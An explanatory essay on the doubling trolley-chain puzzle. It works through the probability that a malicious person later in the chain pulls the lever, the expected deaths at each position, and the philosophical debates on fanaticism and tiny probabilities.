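# A Rare Malicious Person in a Long Chain of Decisions: Should One Gamble That None Exists?

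## The puzzle and the argument about evil

The doubling chain is a thought experiment about killing, risk and trust in strangers. A person stands at a lever beside a trolley track. If they pull the lever, a trolley kills one person tied to the track and the chain ends. If they leave it alone, the trolley goes down an empty track to a second person, who faces the same choice with two people tied down. If the second person also leaves the lever alone, a third faces the choice with four, and the number keeps doubling. Nobody dies if everyone leaves the lever alone.

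The puzzle is a variant of the trolley problem, which moral philosophers have argued over since the 1960s, though it circulates mainly as an internet joke. People who argue about it online keep returning to the worry that someone along the line may want to kill. Whether that worry could justify killing the first victim depends on arithmetic, ethics, and small details of the rules that most versions leave vague.

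### The rules

*AI Roundtable Poll · 34 models*, a page where the software vendor Opper put a user's question to a panel of language models, states the rules precisely. The first person has one victim on the track. The number doubles with each refusal to pull the lever, and the chain stops at the 34th person, who finds everyone else on Earth tied down. If all 34 refuse, everyone goes free. Below, "the standard chain" means this version.

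To *pull* is to kill the people now on the track and end the chain. To *pass* is to kill nobody and give the next person the same choice with twice as many people on the track. The first person can therefore kill one person or let the second person decide whether to kill two.

The chain ends at 34 because the world runs out of people. Person *k* comes after *k* − 1 doublings, so 2^(*k* − 1) people are at risk when that person decides.

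| Person in the chain | People at risk |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1 |
| 2nd | 2 |
| 10th | 512 |
| 20th | 524,288 |
| 25th | 16,777,216 |
| 30th | 536,870,912 |
| 33rd | 4,294,967,296 |
| 34th | 8,589,934,592 |

A 35th person would need about 17 billion victims, roughly twice the number of people alive. Thirty-four people make only 33 doublings, because the first person starts with a single victim. Even 2^33 exceeds the world's population by a few hundred million, so the last track holds slightly fewer people than exact doubling requires. The difference does not affect anything important, and the power of two is easier to calculate with.

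People spared by a pass must also go back on the track later, because there would not be enough new victims to fill the 33rd person's track. The last track holds everyone except the 34th person, including the 33 people who passed earlier. Someone who passes at the start therefore risks their own life as well as the lives of strangers.

### How it differs from the ordinary trolley problem

In the trolley problem that the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967, the driver of a runaway trolley can let it run into five workmen or steer it onto a side track where it will kill one. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a passer-by at a switch, who can either do nothing and let five people die or throw the switch and kill one. She held that the passer-by may throw the switch.

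In the doubling chain, the trolley runs along an empty track as long as people leave the lever alone, so doing nothing harms nobody unless some later person chooses to kill. In Thomson's case, a trolley with failed brakes is already heading for five workmen, who will certainly die if nobody acts, and her passer-by turns it aside. The first person in the chain would instead be killing someone to prevent a crime that perhaps nobody will commit. Agreeing with Thomson about the switch therefore doesn't commit a reader to a position on the chain.

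### Where the puzzle comes from

The doubling chain has no known author. It looks like a cross between two internet jokes whose histories are better recorded.

One of them is a kind of street video. According to *Double It And Give It To The Next Person*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Know Your Meme, a TikTok user began a series on 7 May 2022 in which strangers could take $20 or pass it along so that the seventh person could have it. On 4 July another user let strangers choose between taking five dollars and having him double it for the next person, and that video drew about 4.1 million plays in two months. Parodies followed by September, including one with milkshakes instead of money. In April 2023 a Brazilian comedian posted a sketch in which a prisoner doubles his sentence and hands it to the next man. The sketch already replaces the growing gift with a growing harm, a change the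 trolley version depends on.

The other joke is the trolley drawing. Know Your Meme's separate entry on the trolley problem credits the philosophy professor Jesse Prinz with a comic that he posted some time before 2009 and that other people then altered to make new dilemmas. The Mind Collection's *Trolley Problem Meme* gathers nine such variations, not including the doubling chain, and notes that the original creators are hard to find. Forum users were arguing about the doubling trolley apparently by 2023, in threads that credit nobody with it. In those discussions, the objection about evil people occurs to many readers at once, which may be why it has no recognised author either.

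In the street videos, it is good if somebody eventually says yes, because otherwise no one gets the money. The trolley version replaces the money with deaths, so a good outcome depends on nobody ever saying yes.

### Details that change the answer

Many versions of the puzzle don't specify where the chain stops. The question in Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models* describes one handover and then adds only "And so on". Taken literally, that gives an endless chain, in which no one ever reaches the point where the captives go free. If each new person has even a slight chance of pulling, and that chance never shrinks towards zero, someone will eventually pull. An endless chain also has no last person from whom to start *backward induction*, the method of solving a sequence of choices by settling the last one first and reasoning back to the start. In the standard chain, passing is better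 for the last person because it frees everyone and no one is left who could pull.

The puzzle also depends on what happens after the final pass. Some readers have objected that if all of humanity is lying on the track, nobody is left to untie them, so humanity dies out even if everyone passes. Under that rule, somebody has to pull for anyone to survive, and pulling at the first turn kills the fewest people. The standard chain avoids this by stipulating that everyone goes free after the 34th pass. Without that stipulation there would be little to argue about, because passing would only delay the deaths and increase their number.

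The puzzle also depends on what happens when a person does nothing. In the standard chain, leaving the lever alone passes the decision to the next person, so someone who faints, freezes or refuses to take part spares the people on the track. If the setup were reversed, so that the trolley hit the victims unless someone pulled the lever to pass the decision on, anyone who panicked and did nothing would kill them. A long chain would then be dangerous even if nobody in it had bad intentions. The reversal also changes the ethics, because a person could kill by failing to act.

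What later people know also matters. If the 34th person has never heard that the chain ends there, they might pull because they believe they are preventing something even worse, and kill almost everyone alive for no reason. The standard chain therefore assumes that everybody knows the rules and can see how many people are on the track, which is enough to work out their own place in the line. It also assumes that nobody in the chain can talk to anyone else in it. The money videos mostly worked the same way. The Brandeis Hoot, a student newspaper, pointed out that the first person in them knows nothing about the next and cannot communicate with them. Some of the videos loosened this by letting the second person halve the sum and send it back, which the standard chain does not allow. The standard chain also omits the earlier vote of 20 to 13 in favour of passing, which Opper told the language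 models about in its 34-person question. A person who knew of such a vote would have a hint about what the others were likely to do.

The choice also depends on a person's position in the line. In a variant with the same title as the open-ended one, Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate · 6 models*, 24 people have already passed and about 16 million lives are at stake. This variant leaves the end of the chain open. In the standard chain, the person at the lever would be 25th, with nine people still to come. The worst outcome of passing would be about 512 times as bad as pulling, compared with more than eight billion times as bad for the first person. But pulling now means killing 16 million people, and hardly anyone feels that this is morally a scaled-up version of killing one.

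Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll · 14 models* has the variant that best isolates the worry about evil, because it removes the strangers. The trolley returns each time to the same person, who makes every choice alone and saves everyone by never pulling. That person must trust themselves to pass 34 times, which for most people is a much smaller worry than trusting 33 strangers. The variant also includes a harm that other versions ignore, since passing to the end terrifies more than eight billion people by tying them to a railway track. The standard chain counts only deaths. Anyone who gives serious weight to the terror has a further reason to pull early, but it would have to be strong enough to justify killing a person to spare others a fright.

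### The argument

People might pull the lever for different reasons, and the argument about evil concerns only one of them. A *malicious person* pulls because they want people to die, like someone fifth in line who wants to watch the sixteen people on the track die. A *preventive puller* kills to stop a larger killing later, like a frightened tenth person who kills 512 people so that nobody after them can kill 1,024 or more. Others might pull by mistake because they misunderstand what the lever does. Nobody who understands the rules can be a preventive puller in 34th place, since there is no later killing to prevent.

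The *malice rate*, written *p*, is the probability that any given later person is malicious. If one person in every thousand would pull for the pleasure of it, and people in the chain are chosen at random, *p* is 0.001. *Expected deaths* are the sum of each possible death toll multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance that 500 people die, with no deaths otherwise, comes to five expected deaths, although the actual toll would be either zero or 500.

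The argument itself is short:

1. Passing is safe only if nobody later in the chain pulls.
2. The chain is long. In the standard version 33 people come after the first.
3. Some people are malicious.
4. So whoever passes is gambling that none of those people is further along the chain.

All of these claims are factual. The opening premise and the count of 33 come from the puzzle's rules, so the only premise that needs outside evidence is that some people are malicious. The conclusion then follows as long as nobody has screened the people in the chain, but it is weaker than it sounds. Passing is a gamble that none of 33 particular strangers, a group about the size of a school class, is malicious, not that the world contains no malicious people. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is gambling in the same sense, and hardly anyone thinks that kitchen shops should close. Whether passing is a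 bad gamble depends on the malice rate and on how fast the stakes grow, and in the chain they grow very fast.

Nor do the four steps tell anyone to pull. To get that far the argument needs a moral premise, which people who put it forward seldom state:

5. It is wrong to take this gamble with other people's lives when killing those now on the track would prevent it.
6. So the first person should pull.

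Someone can grant every fact in the argument and still reject its two moral assumptions. The first is that deaths at a stranger's hands weigh against the person who passed much as a death at that person's own hands would. The second is that one may kill somebody who threatens no one because of what an unidentified third party might do. The reasoning is awkward even for those who accept both assumptions, because passing is unsafe if anyone later pulls, including people whom this argument has persuaded to pull. The more convincing the argument is, the more people later in the chain will pull to prevent worse, and each of them will kill more people than the first person would have.

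The puzzle has five competing answers. One is that the first person should kill now, because one certain death is a smaller loss than the expected deaths from passing. Another is that nobody should kill, whatever later people may do, because the guilt for a later killing belongs to whoever commits it. A more hopeful answer is to trust the others, who have the same reasons to pass and can also see that everyone survives if everyone passes. Some would instead treat every stranger in the line as possibly malicious, because the malicious ones can't be identified in advance. The last answer is to change the chain so that no single person has the power to kill everyone on the track.

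## How a small share of malicious people changes the outcome

People who discuss the puzzle tend to conflate the effect of the malice rate with the effect of how fast the stakes grow. The two effects are easier to separate if we start with a chain in which the stakes stay constant.

### If the stakes stayed the same

Suppose that every person in the chain finds one victim on the track. The first person passes. Each of the 33 later people is malicious with probability *p*, independently of the others, and everybody who isn't malicious passes too. A single later person passes with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one of them is malicious is the remainder:

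1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 33, the chance that everyone passes is 0.99^33, or about 72%, so there is a 28% chance that somebody pulls. At the same rate, a killing becomes more likely than not once there are 69 later people. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Why Things Go Wrong* makes the same point about machines. Even if every part works 99% of the time, a machine with enough parts will probably fail somewhere, which is why spacecraft carry backup systems.

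Most people underestimate such chances. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Farnam Street's *Mental Model*, observed that a reactor or a human body can have a high chance of failing even when each component has only a slight one. One forum user underestimated the risk in the doubling chain in the same way, putting the chance of getting through 32 people without meeting a killer at 95% if 1% of people are malicious. Another user calculated it as 72%.

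The same formula applies wherever a single failure is enough to decide the outcome. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses it for groups in which everyone is well-meaning and any one person can launch a project alone. Each person misjudges the project's value by some random amount, and the project launches if anyone overrates it enough to think it worthwhile. If the project is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of that error below zero, a group of four has about a 50% chance of launching it.

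*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) applies the formula to the end of civilisation. In its model, *E* people or states have the means to end civilisation, each uses it in a given year with probability *P*, and the first use is enough. Civilisation then survives *y* years with probability (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and its median survival is about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies this equation to engineered plagues. If 180,000 people with advanced knowledge of genetics each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, median survival would be 3.8 years. With 2,755 such people or organisations, it would be 251 years, but if one of them had a 15% chance per year, it would be 4.2 years.

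These results depend on many people acting year after year, or on one exceptionally reckless person. As an example of the first, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* estimates that each member of a secret American surveillance programme had about a 4 in a million chance per year of exposing it. The programme involved up to 30,000 people and became public after about six years. By contrast, the standard chain has 33 later people who each decide once. At a malice rate of one in a million, the chance that any of them pulls is about 0.003%.

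The existence of malicious people doesn't make passing worse than pulling unless the number of people at risk also grows. If that number stays at one, pulling kills one person for certain, while passing has a 28% chance of killing one person, or 0.28 expected deaths. A longer chain or a higher malice rate brings that figure closer to 1 but can't push it above 1, because at most one person can die.

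### When the stakes double

With doubling, it matters which of the later people pulls. Number them from 1 to 33, so that the first of them is the second person in the chain. The *j*th later person finds 2^*j* people on the track. For that person to be the killer, the *j* − 1 later people before them must all have passed, which has probability (1 − *p*)^(*j* − 1), and they must be malicious themselves, which has probability *p*. Their contribution to the expected deaths is

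2^*j* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*j* − 1)

At a malice rate of 1% the contributions start out tiny. The first later person adds 0.02 expected deaths, the next adds 0.0396 and the one after that about 0.078. Each contribution is 1.98 times the one before, because the number of victims doubles while the chance of getting that far shrinks by 1%. Call this ratio *r*, so that *r* = 2(1 − *p*). The total, *S*, is then

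*S* = 2*p*(1 + *r* + *r*^2 + … + *r*^32)

Multiplying both sides by *r* shifts every term one place along. Subtracting the original line cancels everything except the two ends:

*rS* − *S* = 2*p*(*r*^33 − 1)

Dividing by *r* − 1, which equals 1 − 2*p*, gives the expected deaths if the first person passes:

*S* = 2*p*[(2(1 − *p*))^33 − 1] / (1 − 2*p*)

The division fails when *p* is exactly one half, but in that case every later person adds one expected death and the total is 33.

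For *p* = 1%, the expected number of deaths is about 126 million (1.98^33, or about 6.17 billion, times 0.02/0.98), compared with one death if the first person pulls. The 34th person accounts for about half of the expected deaths, and the last five people together account for about 97%.

For *p* = one in a million, expected deaths are about 17,000 if the first person passes. The chance that anyone dies is only 0.003%, but the average toll in those cases is around 520 million. The formula does not settle the moral question of whether a person should kill because of such an average.

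The argument also holds for growth much slower than doubling. If each track holds *g* times as many people as the last, *g* replaces 2 throughout the derivation. At a malice rate of 1%, with 33 later people, passing and pulling come out equal when each track holds only about 7% more people than the one before. Slower growth favours passing. The chain would have to start with a large group, so that fractions of a person didn't matter.

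### How rare malice would have to be

The *break-even rate* is the malice rate *p* at which passing and pulling have the same expected deaths. For the first person, this rate is so low that (1 − *p*) is almost 1, so the expected deaths from passing are very nearly *p* × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2^33), or *p* × (2^34 − 2). Setting this equal to the one death from pulling gives a break-even rate of 1 in 17,179,869,182, or about 1 in 17 billion.

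A figure of 1 in 8 billion has circulated in forum discussions. It comes from the same reasoning, but the sum stops at 2^32, which leaves out the 34th person and therefore the track with nearly everyone on it. That track holds about as many people as all the others combined, so the figure is off by a factor of two. By coincidence, 1 in 8.6 billion is the correct break-even rate for the second person, who has 32 people still to come.

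A rate of 1 in 17 billion amounts to less than one malicious person on Earth. If there were exactly one, and the chain drew its members at random, *p* would be about 1 in 8 billion and the expected number of deaths from passing would be about two. So on this measure, the first person should pass only if they are practically certain that nobody alive is malicious.

Nobody knows the true rate of malicious people, but this uncertainty doesn't help the case for passing much. Someone who is 99% sure that no malicious people exist, but gives a 1% chance to a malice rate of 1%, still faces 1.26 million expected deaths. Expected deaths fall below one only if they put the chance of the 1% rate at less than 1 in 126 million. Uncertainty does lower the total somewhat. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or 2%, it averages 1%, but expected deaths are about 92 million, compared with 126 million if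 the rate is known to be 1%.

### How position changes the answer

Anyone in the chain can use the formula by replacing 33 with *m*, the number of people still to come, and multiplying the result by the number of people now on the track. The table gives the break-even rate at several positions and, for a malice rate of 1%, the expected deaths if the person at that position and every later person who isn't malicious pass.

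| Person | People on the track | Break-even rate | Expected deaths from passing, *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 in 17 billion | 126 million |
| 2nd | 2 | 1 in 8.6 billion | 127 million |
| 10th | 512 | 1 in 34 million | 138 million |
| 20th | 524,288 | 1 in 33,000 | 152 million |
| 25th | 16,777,216 | 0.1% | 160 million |
| 28th | 134,217,728 | 0.8% | 162 million |
| 29th | 268,435,456 | 1.7% | 161 million |
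| 30th | 536,870,912 | 3.6% | 157 million |
| 32nd | 2,147,483,648 | 19% | 128 million |
| 33rd | 4,294,967,296 | 50% | 86 million |
| 34th | 8,589,934,592 | none | 0 |

The number of deaths from pulling doubles at every step, while the expected deaths from passing barely change for most of the chain. Almost all of those expected deaths come from the last few tracks, which are still ahead for both the 2nd person and the 25th. The expected deaths from passing rise slightly at first, because anyone who gets a turn knows that nobody earlier has ended the chain. They fall only once the people with the largest tracks have had their turns.

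If the malice rate is 1%, someone who only wants to minimise expected deaths would pull anywhere up to 28th place and pass from 29th place onwards. The 28th person would kill 134 million people to remove a chance of about 6% that one of the six people still to come is malicious and kills even more. If the malice rate is one in a million, the last person who would pull with the same aim is the 15th, with 16,384 people on the track.

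The 33rd person has the simplest choice. Only one stranger remains, who could kill twice as many people, so passing is worth the risk whenever that stranger is more likely than not to be harmless. The 34th person has no break-even rate, because passing frees everyone.

These figures assume that ordinary people always pass. Suppose instead that they all follow the expected-deaths rule and that the malice rate is 1%. If the first person passes, the second will pull whether malicious or not, so the expected deaths from passing fall from 126 million to two, but pulling kills only one. The same reasoning applies to everyone up to the 27th person, because the next person will certainly pull and kill twice as many. Everyone after the 28th person passes unless they are malicious, so for the 28th the table's figure applies and the rule still favours pulling.

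### Why rare malice is worse than common malice

In the standard chain, expected deaths rise with the malice rate only up to about 3%, where they peak at about 200 million. They then fall to about 66 million at a rate of 10%, 3.6 million at 20%, and 33 at 50%. If everyone after the first person were malicious, the second person would pull immediately and two people would die.

Whoever pulls the lever ends the chain, so billions die only if a malicious person is in one of the last places and everyone before them has passed. A higher malice rate makes the first condition more likely but the second less likely. The chance that the 34th person is the first malicious one is *p*(1 − *p*)^32, which is greatest when *p* is 1 in 33, or about 3%. At that rate the chain contains one malicious person on average. At 20% it contains between six and seven, and it is extremely unlikely that all of them are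 near the end.

If exactly one of the 33 later people is malicious, and is equally likely to be in any place, expected deaths are (2^34 − 2)/33, or about 521 million. With two malicious people placed at random among the 33, expected deaths fall to about 33 million, and with three, to about 3 million. A killing is certain in all three cases, but each additional malicious person makes it more likely to happen early, when the number of people on the track is still small.

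Even at high malice rates, passing is not the better choice for the first person, because it leads to at least two deaths at any rate from 3% upwards, while killing leads to one. The first person stands to prevent the fewest deaths by killing when the world is full of murderers, and the most when murderers are scarce.

### The patient malicious person

So far the malicious people have pulled at the first opportunity, but someone who wants as many deaths as possible may do better to wait. A *patient malicious person* in tenth place could kill 512 people, but could also pass and hope that another malicious person further along kills a hundred million. Passing makes sense only for someone who cares about the total number of deaths, whoever causes them. Each member of the chain gets only one turn, so a murderer who insists on killing personally gains nothing by passing.

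The patient malicious person compares the number of people now on the track with the expected deaths from passing, just as someone trying to save lives would, but chooses the option with more deaths. At a malice rate of 1%, the person trying to save lives pulls up to 28th place and passes after that, while the patient malicious person does the reverse. Forum users have noticed the odd result that, early in the chain, the person trying to minimise deaths kills people and the would-be mass murderer lets everyone go.

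If all malicious people are patient and everyone else passes, only the last six people in the chain are dangerous at that malice rate. The chance that anyone dies falls from 28% to 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%. But expected deaths rise from 126 million to about 162 million, because nobody ends the chain early, when a pull would kill few people. When somebody does pull, the average death toll is nearly 2.8 billion, up from about 450 million.

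The next table compares the two kinds of malicious person, assuming ordinary people always pass. "Patient" means every malicious person waits as long as waiting raises the expected number of deaths.

| Malice rate | Chance of any death, impulsive | Expected deaths, impulsive | Chance of any death, patient | Expected deaths, patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.003% | 17,000 | 0.002% | 17,000 |
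| 0.1% | 3% | 17 million | 0.9% | 17 million |
| 1% | 28% | 126 million | 6% | 162 million |
| 3% | 63% | 201 million | 14% | 454 million |
| 10% | 97% | 66 million | 27% | 1.3 billion |
| 20% | 99.9% | 3.6 million | 36% | 2.2 billion |

Patience makes hardly any difference when malice is very rare, because a chain with one malicious person is unlikely to contain another to wait for. At higher rates, patience removes the peak at 3%, and expected deaths keep rising with the malice rate, to more than two billion at 20%. Common malice therefore ends the chain early only if the killers are impulsive. Real malicious people would presumably be a mixture of patient and impulsive, and many would not calculate whether waiting would kill more people.

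### If the chain never ends

In the open-ended versions of the puzzle, somebody eventually pulls with probability 1 if every new person has the same chance *p* of doing so. At a malice rate of 1%, this takes 100 people on average.

Even then, constant stakes would give no reason to pull. Passing would lead to one certain death at a later person's hands, the same toll as pulling now. With any growth at all, passing becomes worse. If each track holds *g* times as many people as the one before, and the sum is finite, the expected deaths from passing are

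*gp* / (1 − *g*(1 − *p*))

times the number now on the track. This is greater than 1 whenever *g* is greater than 1. It can also be far greater than the growth rate would suggest. With growth of 1% per step and a malice rate of 1%, passing has 101 times the expected deaths of pulling.

The formula holds only if *g*(1 − *p*) is less than 1. Otherwise each new term in the sum is at least as large as the last, and the total grows without limit. Manrubia and Zanette's *Stochastic multiplicative processes with reset events* reports the same boundary in a physics model where a quantity keeps multiplying until a random event resets it to its starting value. The quantity's average levels off if the growth factor times the chance of continuing is below 1, and grows without limit if that product is above 1.

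When the stakes double at each step, the expected deaths from passing are infinite if the malice rate *p* is one half or lower. Above one half, they are 2*p*/(2*p* − 1) times the expected deaths from pulling, or six times at 60% and three times at 75%. In the open-ended debate that Opper ran among language models, Gemini 3.5 Flash changed its vote to pulling after deriving this result by a shortcut. It treated each later person's position as a copy of the present one with the stakes doubled, and solved the resulting equation. The shortcut is sound for malice rates above one half. Below one half, the equation gives a negative number of deaths (at 1%, about −0.02 for each person on the track), which is a sign that no finite answer exists.

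An infinite expectation is an awkward guide to action. The actual death toll is always finite, because somebody always pulls eventually. But the comparison favors pulling at every position, however many people are on the track. Someone who found a billion people there would have to kill them all to avoid an infinite expected loss, even if only one stranger in a trillion were malicious.

The same difficulty arises in the Shooting Room, a puzzle John Leslie published in 1996. A group of people enters a room and somebody rolls two dice. On a double six, everyone in the room is shot and the game ends. On any other roll, they leave safely and enough new people enter to make the running total of players ten times as large. Each player has a 1 in 36 chance of dying, yet about 90% of all players die, because the last group is by far the largest. A doubling chain with no limit on its length and new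 captives on every track works similarly. Each captive faces a person who pulls with probability *p*, perhaps 1%, but once the chain has ended, more than half of everyone ever placed on a track has died.

Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock, in *The Shooting-Room Paradox and Conditionalizing on Measurably Challenged Sets* (1999), argued that on the standard theory of probability only the reasoning that leads to 1 in 36 is valid. *Unbounded Expectations and the Shooting Room* objects to their solution and attributes the paradox to the infinite expected number of players. When the chance of surviving a roll drops below one in ten, that number becomes finite and the paradox disappears. The same paper cites the philosopher Richard Jeffrey on the St Petersburg game, a coin-tossing bet with infinite expected winnings. Jeffrey wrote that anyone who offers the bet is lying, because no bank could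 cover it. An endless doubling chain would likewise need an unlimited supply of captives. If the chain has to stop at the 34th person because the world has run out of captives, the expected number of deaths at a malice rate of 1% falls from infinity to 126 million.

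## The case for killing one person now

Going by expected deaths, the first person should pull the lever unless the malice rate is below about 1 in 17 billion. This argument therefore depends much less on a contested estimate of how likely the harm is than most arguments from expected harm do. Two people whose estimates of the malice rate differ by a factor of ten thousand can still agree on whether to pull the lever.

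Acting on the arithmetic requires the moral claim that a chance of many deaths is as bad as its expected number of deaths. Defenders can support this claim by asking what people would want before they knew who would be on the first track. If the first person will pull, each person on Earth has about a 1 in 8.6 billion chance of being the victim. If everyone who isn't malicious will pass, the average person's chance of dying is about 1 in 68 at a malice rate of 1%. At a rate of one in a million, it is about 2 in a million, which is still 17,000 times the risk from pulling. People who thought only of their own safety would therefore want the first person to pull. But nobody agreed to this lottery, which matters a great deal to people who think the first person may not kill whatever the numbers are.

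### Expected deaths and worst cases

Some people reach the same answer by comparing the worst possible result of each choice and picking the choice whose worst result is less bad. For the first person, the worst result of pulling is one death, and the worst result of passing is about 8.6 billion deaths. People can use this rule without estimating the malice rate, as long as they accept that a malicious person is possible. The rule appeals to people who distrust invented probabilities, and nobody has measured how often strangers would pull a lever like this one.

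The two rules differ late in the chain. At a malice rate of 1%, someone minimising expected deaths would stop pulling after 28th place. Someone minimising the worst outcome would keep pulling up to 33rd place, because the last track always holds more people than the one in front of them. Under this second rule, the 33rd person would kill 4.3 billion people rather than trust one stranger, even if only one stranger in a trillion were malicious. At a malice rate of one in a million, the rules begin to differ at 16th place.

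The stronger case for pulling is that it leads to fewer expected deaths. The worst-case rule also favors pulling, but a person who applied it to the rest of life could hardly cross a road. If the rule gets the first person's choice right, it does so only because it happens to agree with the comparison of expected deaths.

### Tiny chances of enormous harm

Many people can follow the arithmetic and still think it absurd to kill someone because of a catastrophe that will almost certainly never happen. Philosophers discuss this worry under the name *fanaticism*. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) defines it as the view that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value *v*, there is some finite value *V* so large that a chance ε of *V* is better than *v* for certain. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) also gives a version for disasters, which says that for every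 bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is even worse.

The best-known example is Pascal's mugging. In the version in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), a stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension if you hand over a small amount of money. You don't believe him, but you can't put the chance that he is honest at zero. If you maximise expected happiness, and there is no limit to how much extra happiness counts, he can get you to pay by promising enough happy days.

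The chain's numbers come from its rules and stop at 8.6 billion, whereas the mugger can invent any number he likes. Because of this limit, a person can kill at the first turn without being a fanatic. A fanatic would kill to prevent a large enough disaster however small its probability, but someone minimising expected deaths in the standard chain passes once the malice rate is low enough. The objection therefore has to be about particular malice rates.

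At a malice rate of 1%, the case for ignoring the risk is very weak. The chance that somebody later pulls is 28%, and the chance that more than a billion people die is about 3%. People do often treat a risk of a few percent as nothing. Wilkinson cites research in which many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He calls that foolish, which seems right.

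At a rate of one in a million, the chance that anybody dies is about 1 in 30,000, so the objection deserves an answer. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* agrees with the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that wearing a seatbelt against a very small risk isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for a one-in-a-million chance of something very large. The first person in the chain would have to kill somebody, which is a far greater sacrifice than putting on a seatbelt.

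### Why the tiny chance is hard to dismiss

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show the difficulty with a story. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1%, so each looks worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies that night.

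Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any theory of risky choices has one of three defects. It may be *reckless*, meaning that it requires giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a big enough one. It may be *timid*, meaning that at some point it rules out accepting a slight extra risk, however large the gain. Or it may allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. They add that the same trilemma arises for bad outcomes.

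In the chain, going from one certain death to a 1 in 30,000 chance of 520 million deaths takes about fifteen halvings of the probability, and the death toll nearly quadruples at each halving. An even chance of nearly four deaths seems worse than one certain death. A person who makes the same judgment at every later halving has to agree that passing is worse than killing, even at a malice rate of one in a million. Someone who disagrees has to identify a halving at which the larger death toll no longer outweighs the lower probability.

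One way to stop is to say that badness has a ceiling, so that beyond some point more deaths make an outcome hardly any worse. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of this for bad outcomes, and in the chain the ceiling would have to be very low. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious, passing is the better choice only if no death toll counts for more than about 52,000 deaths. If the chance is 1%, the ceiling has to be below four deaths.

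Wilkinson's arguments are about gains, but they carry over to deaths. Suppose that a person won't kill one stranger to remove a 1 in 30,000 chance of disaster, however many people the disaster would kill. If the person would accept a smaller certain harm, such as a broken finger, to remove that chance, then their answer changes when everything at stake is multiplied by the same factor, although the two choices have the same structure. If they would accept no certain harm, however slight, then somewhere between 1 in 30,000 and certainty there are two almost equal probabilities such that a scratch at the higher one is at least as bad as any catastrophe at the lower one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd. The second does seem absurd, but the first is less clearly so, since many people think killing is special in a way that breaking a finger isn't.

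Wilkinson also gives a stranger argument, about ancient Egypt. Suppose the first person judges each option by how well the whole of history goes, and is unsure how well things went in ancient Egypt. Their choice at the lever can't change what happened there. But if they are unsure enough about it, then for every level of overall badness, passing is more likely than pulling to lead to something worse. Almost any theory of choice says to avoid such an option. So a person who refuses to kill someone to avoid a tiny risk would have to pull if they knew little enough about Egypt, and could return to passing after enough study. Wilkinson then moves the example to the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists have more left to discover. The person knows they would favour passing whatever the research found, but they are not allowed to favour it until they have done the research.

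These arguments make it harder to dismiss a tiny chance, but fanaticism has problems of its own. In an endless chain with a malice rate of 1%, the expected number of deaths from passing is infinite, so passing ranks as worse than any death toll it could actually produce, even a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory has this kind of problem, whether or not it uses expected values.

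Even in the standard chain, the stakes are limited only if we count deaths alone. A pull by the 34th person would also end human history, because one survivor can't continue it. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) describes longtermism, the view that the far future matters more than anything else because so many people might live in it. If human extinction would prevent more than about 420 billion future lives, then at a malice rate of 1% even the 33rd person should kill 4.3 billion people to avoid the risk. But Wilkinson himself argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that the expected value of the whole future may be undefined. If so, expected value theory alone can't rank any real option above another.

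### Ignoring small probabilities

The most direct reply to fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended this approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and named it after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter of 1714.

Someone who ignores small probabilities needs a threshold. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon noticed that people disregard the chance that they will die within the next day, and proposed one in ten thousand as the cutoff. The historian Edward Gibbon, in *Memoirs of My Life and Writings* (1796), answered that this disregard shows thoughtlessness more than good sense. He asked whether we would be completely at ease if a public lottery were about to pick somebody for immediate death and our name were on one of the ten thousand tickets.

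The table applies Buffon's threshold to the total chance that anybody dies if the first person passes.

| Malice rate | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths from passing | First person's choice under Buffon's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 126 million | pull |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 172,000 | pull |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 30,000 | 17,000 | pass |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 30 million | 17 | pass |

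Under this version of the rule, the answer changes at a malice rate of about 1 in 330,000, so the objection works if fewer than about 25,000 people alive would pull the lever out of malice.

It also matters whether the threshold applies to each stranger or to the whole chain. At a rate of 1%, no single stranger has more than a 1% chance of being the killer. Someone who ignored every chance of 1% or less could dismiss each of the 33 strangers in turn, and so dismiss a 28% chance of a massacre. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects to ignoring improbable possibilities partly because the result depends on how one divides them up.

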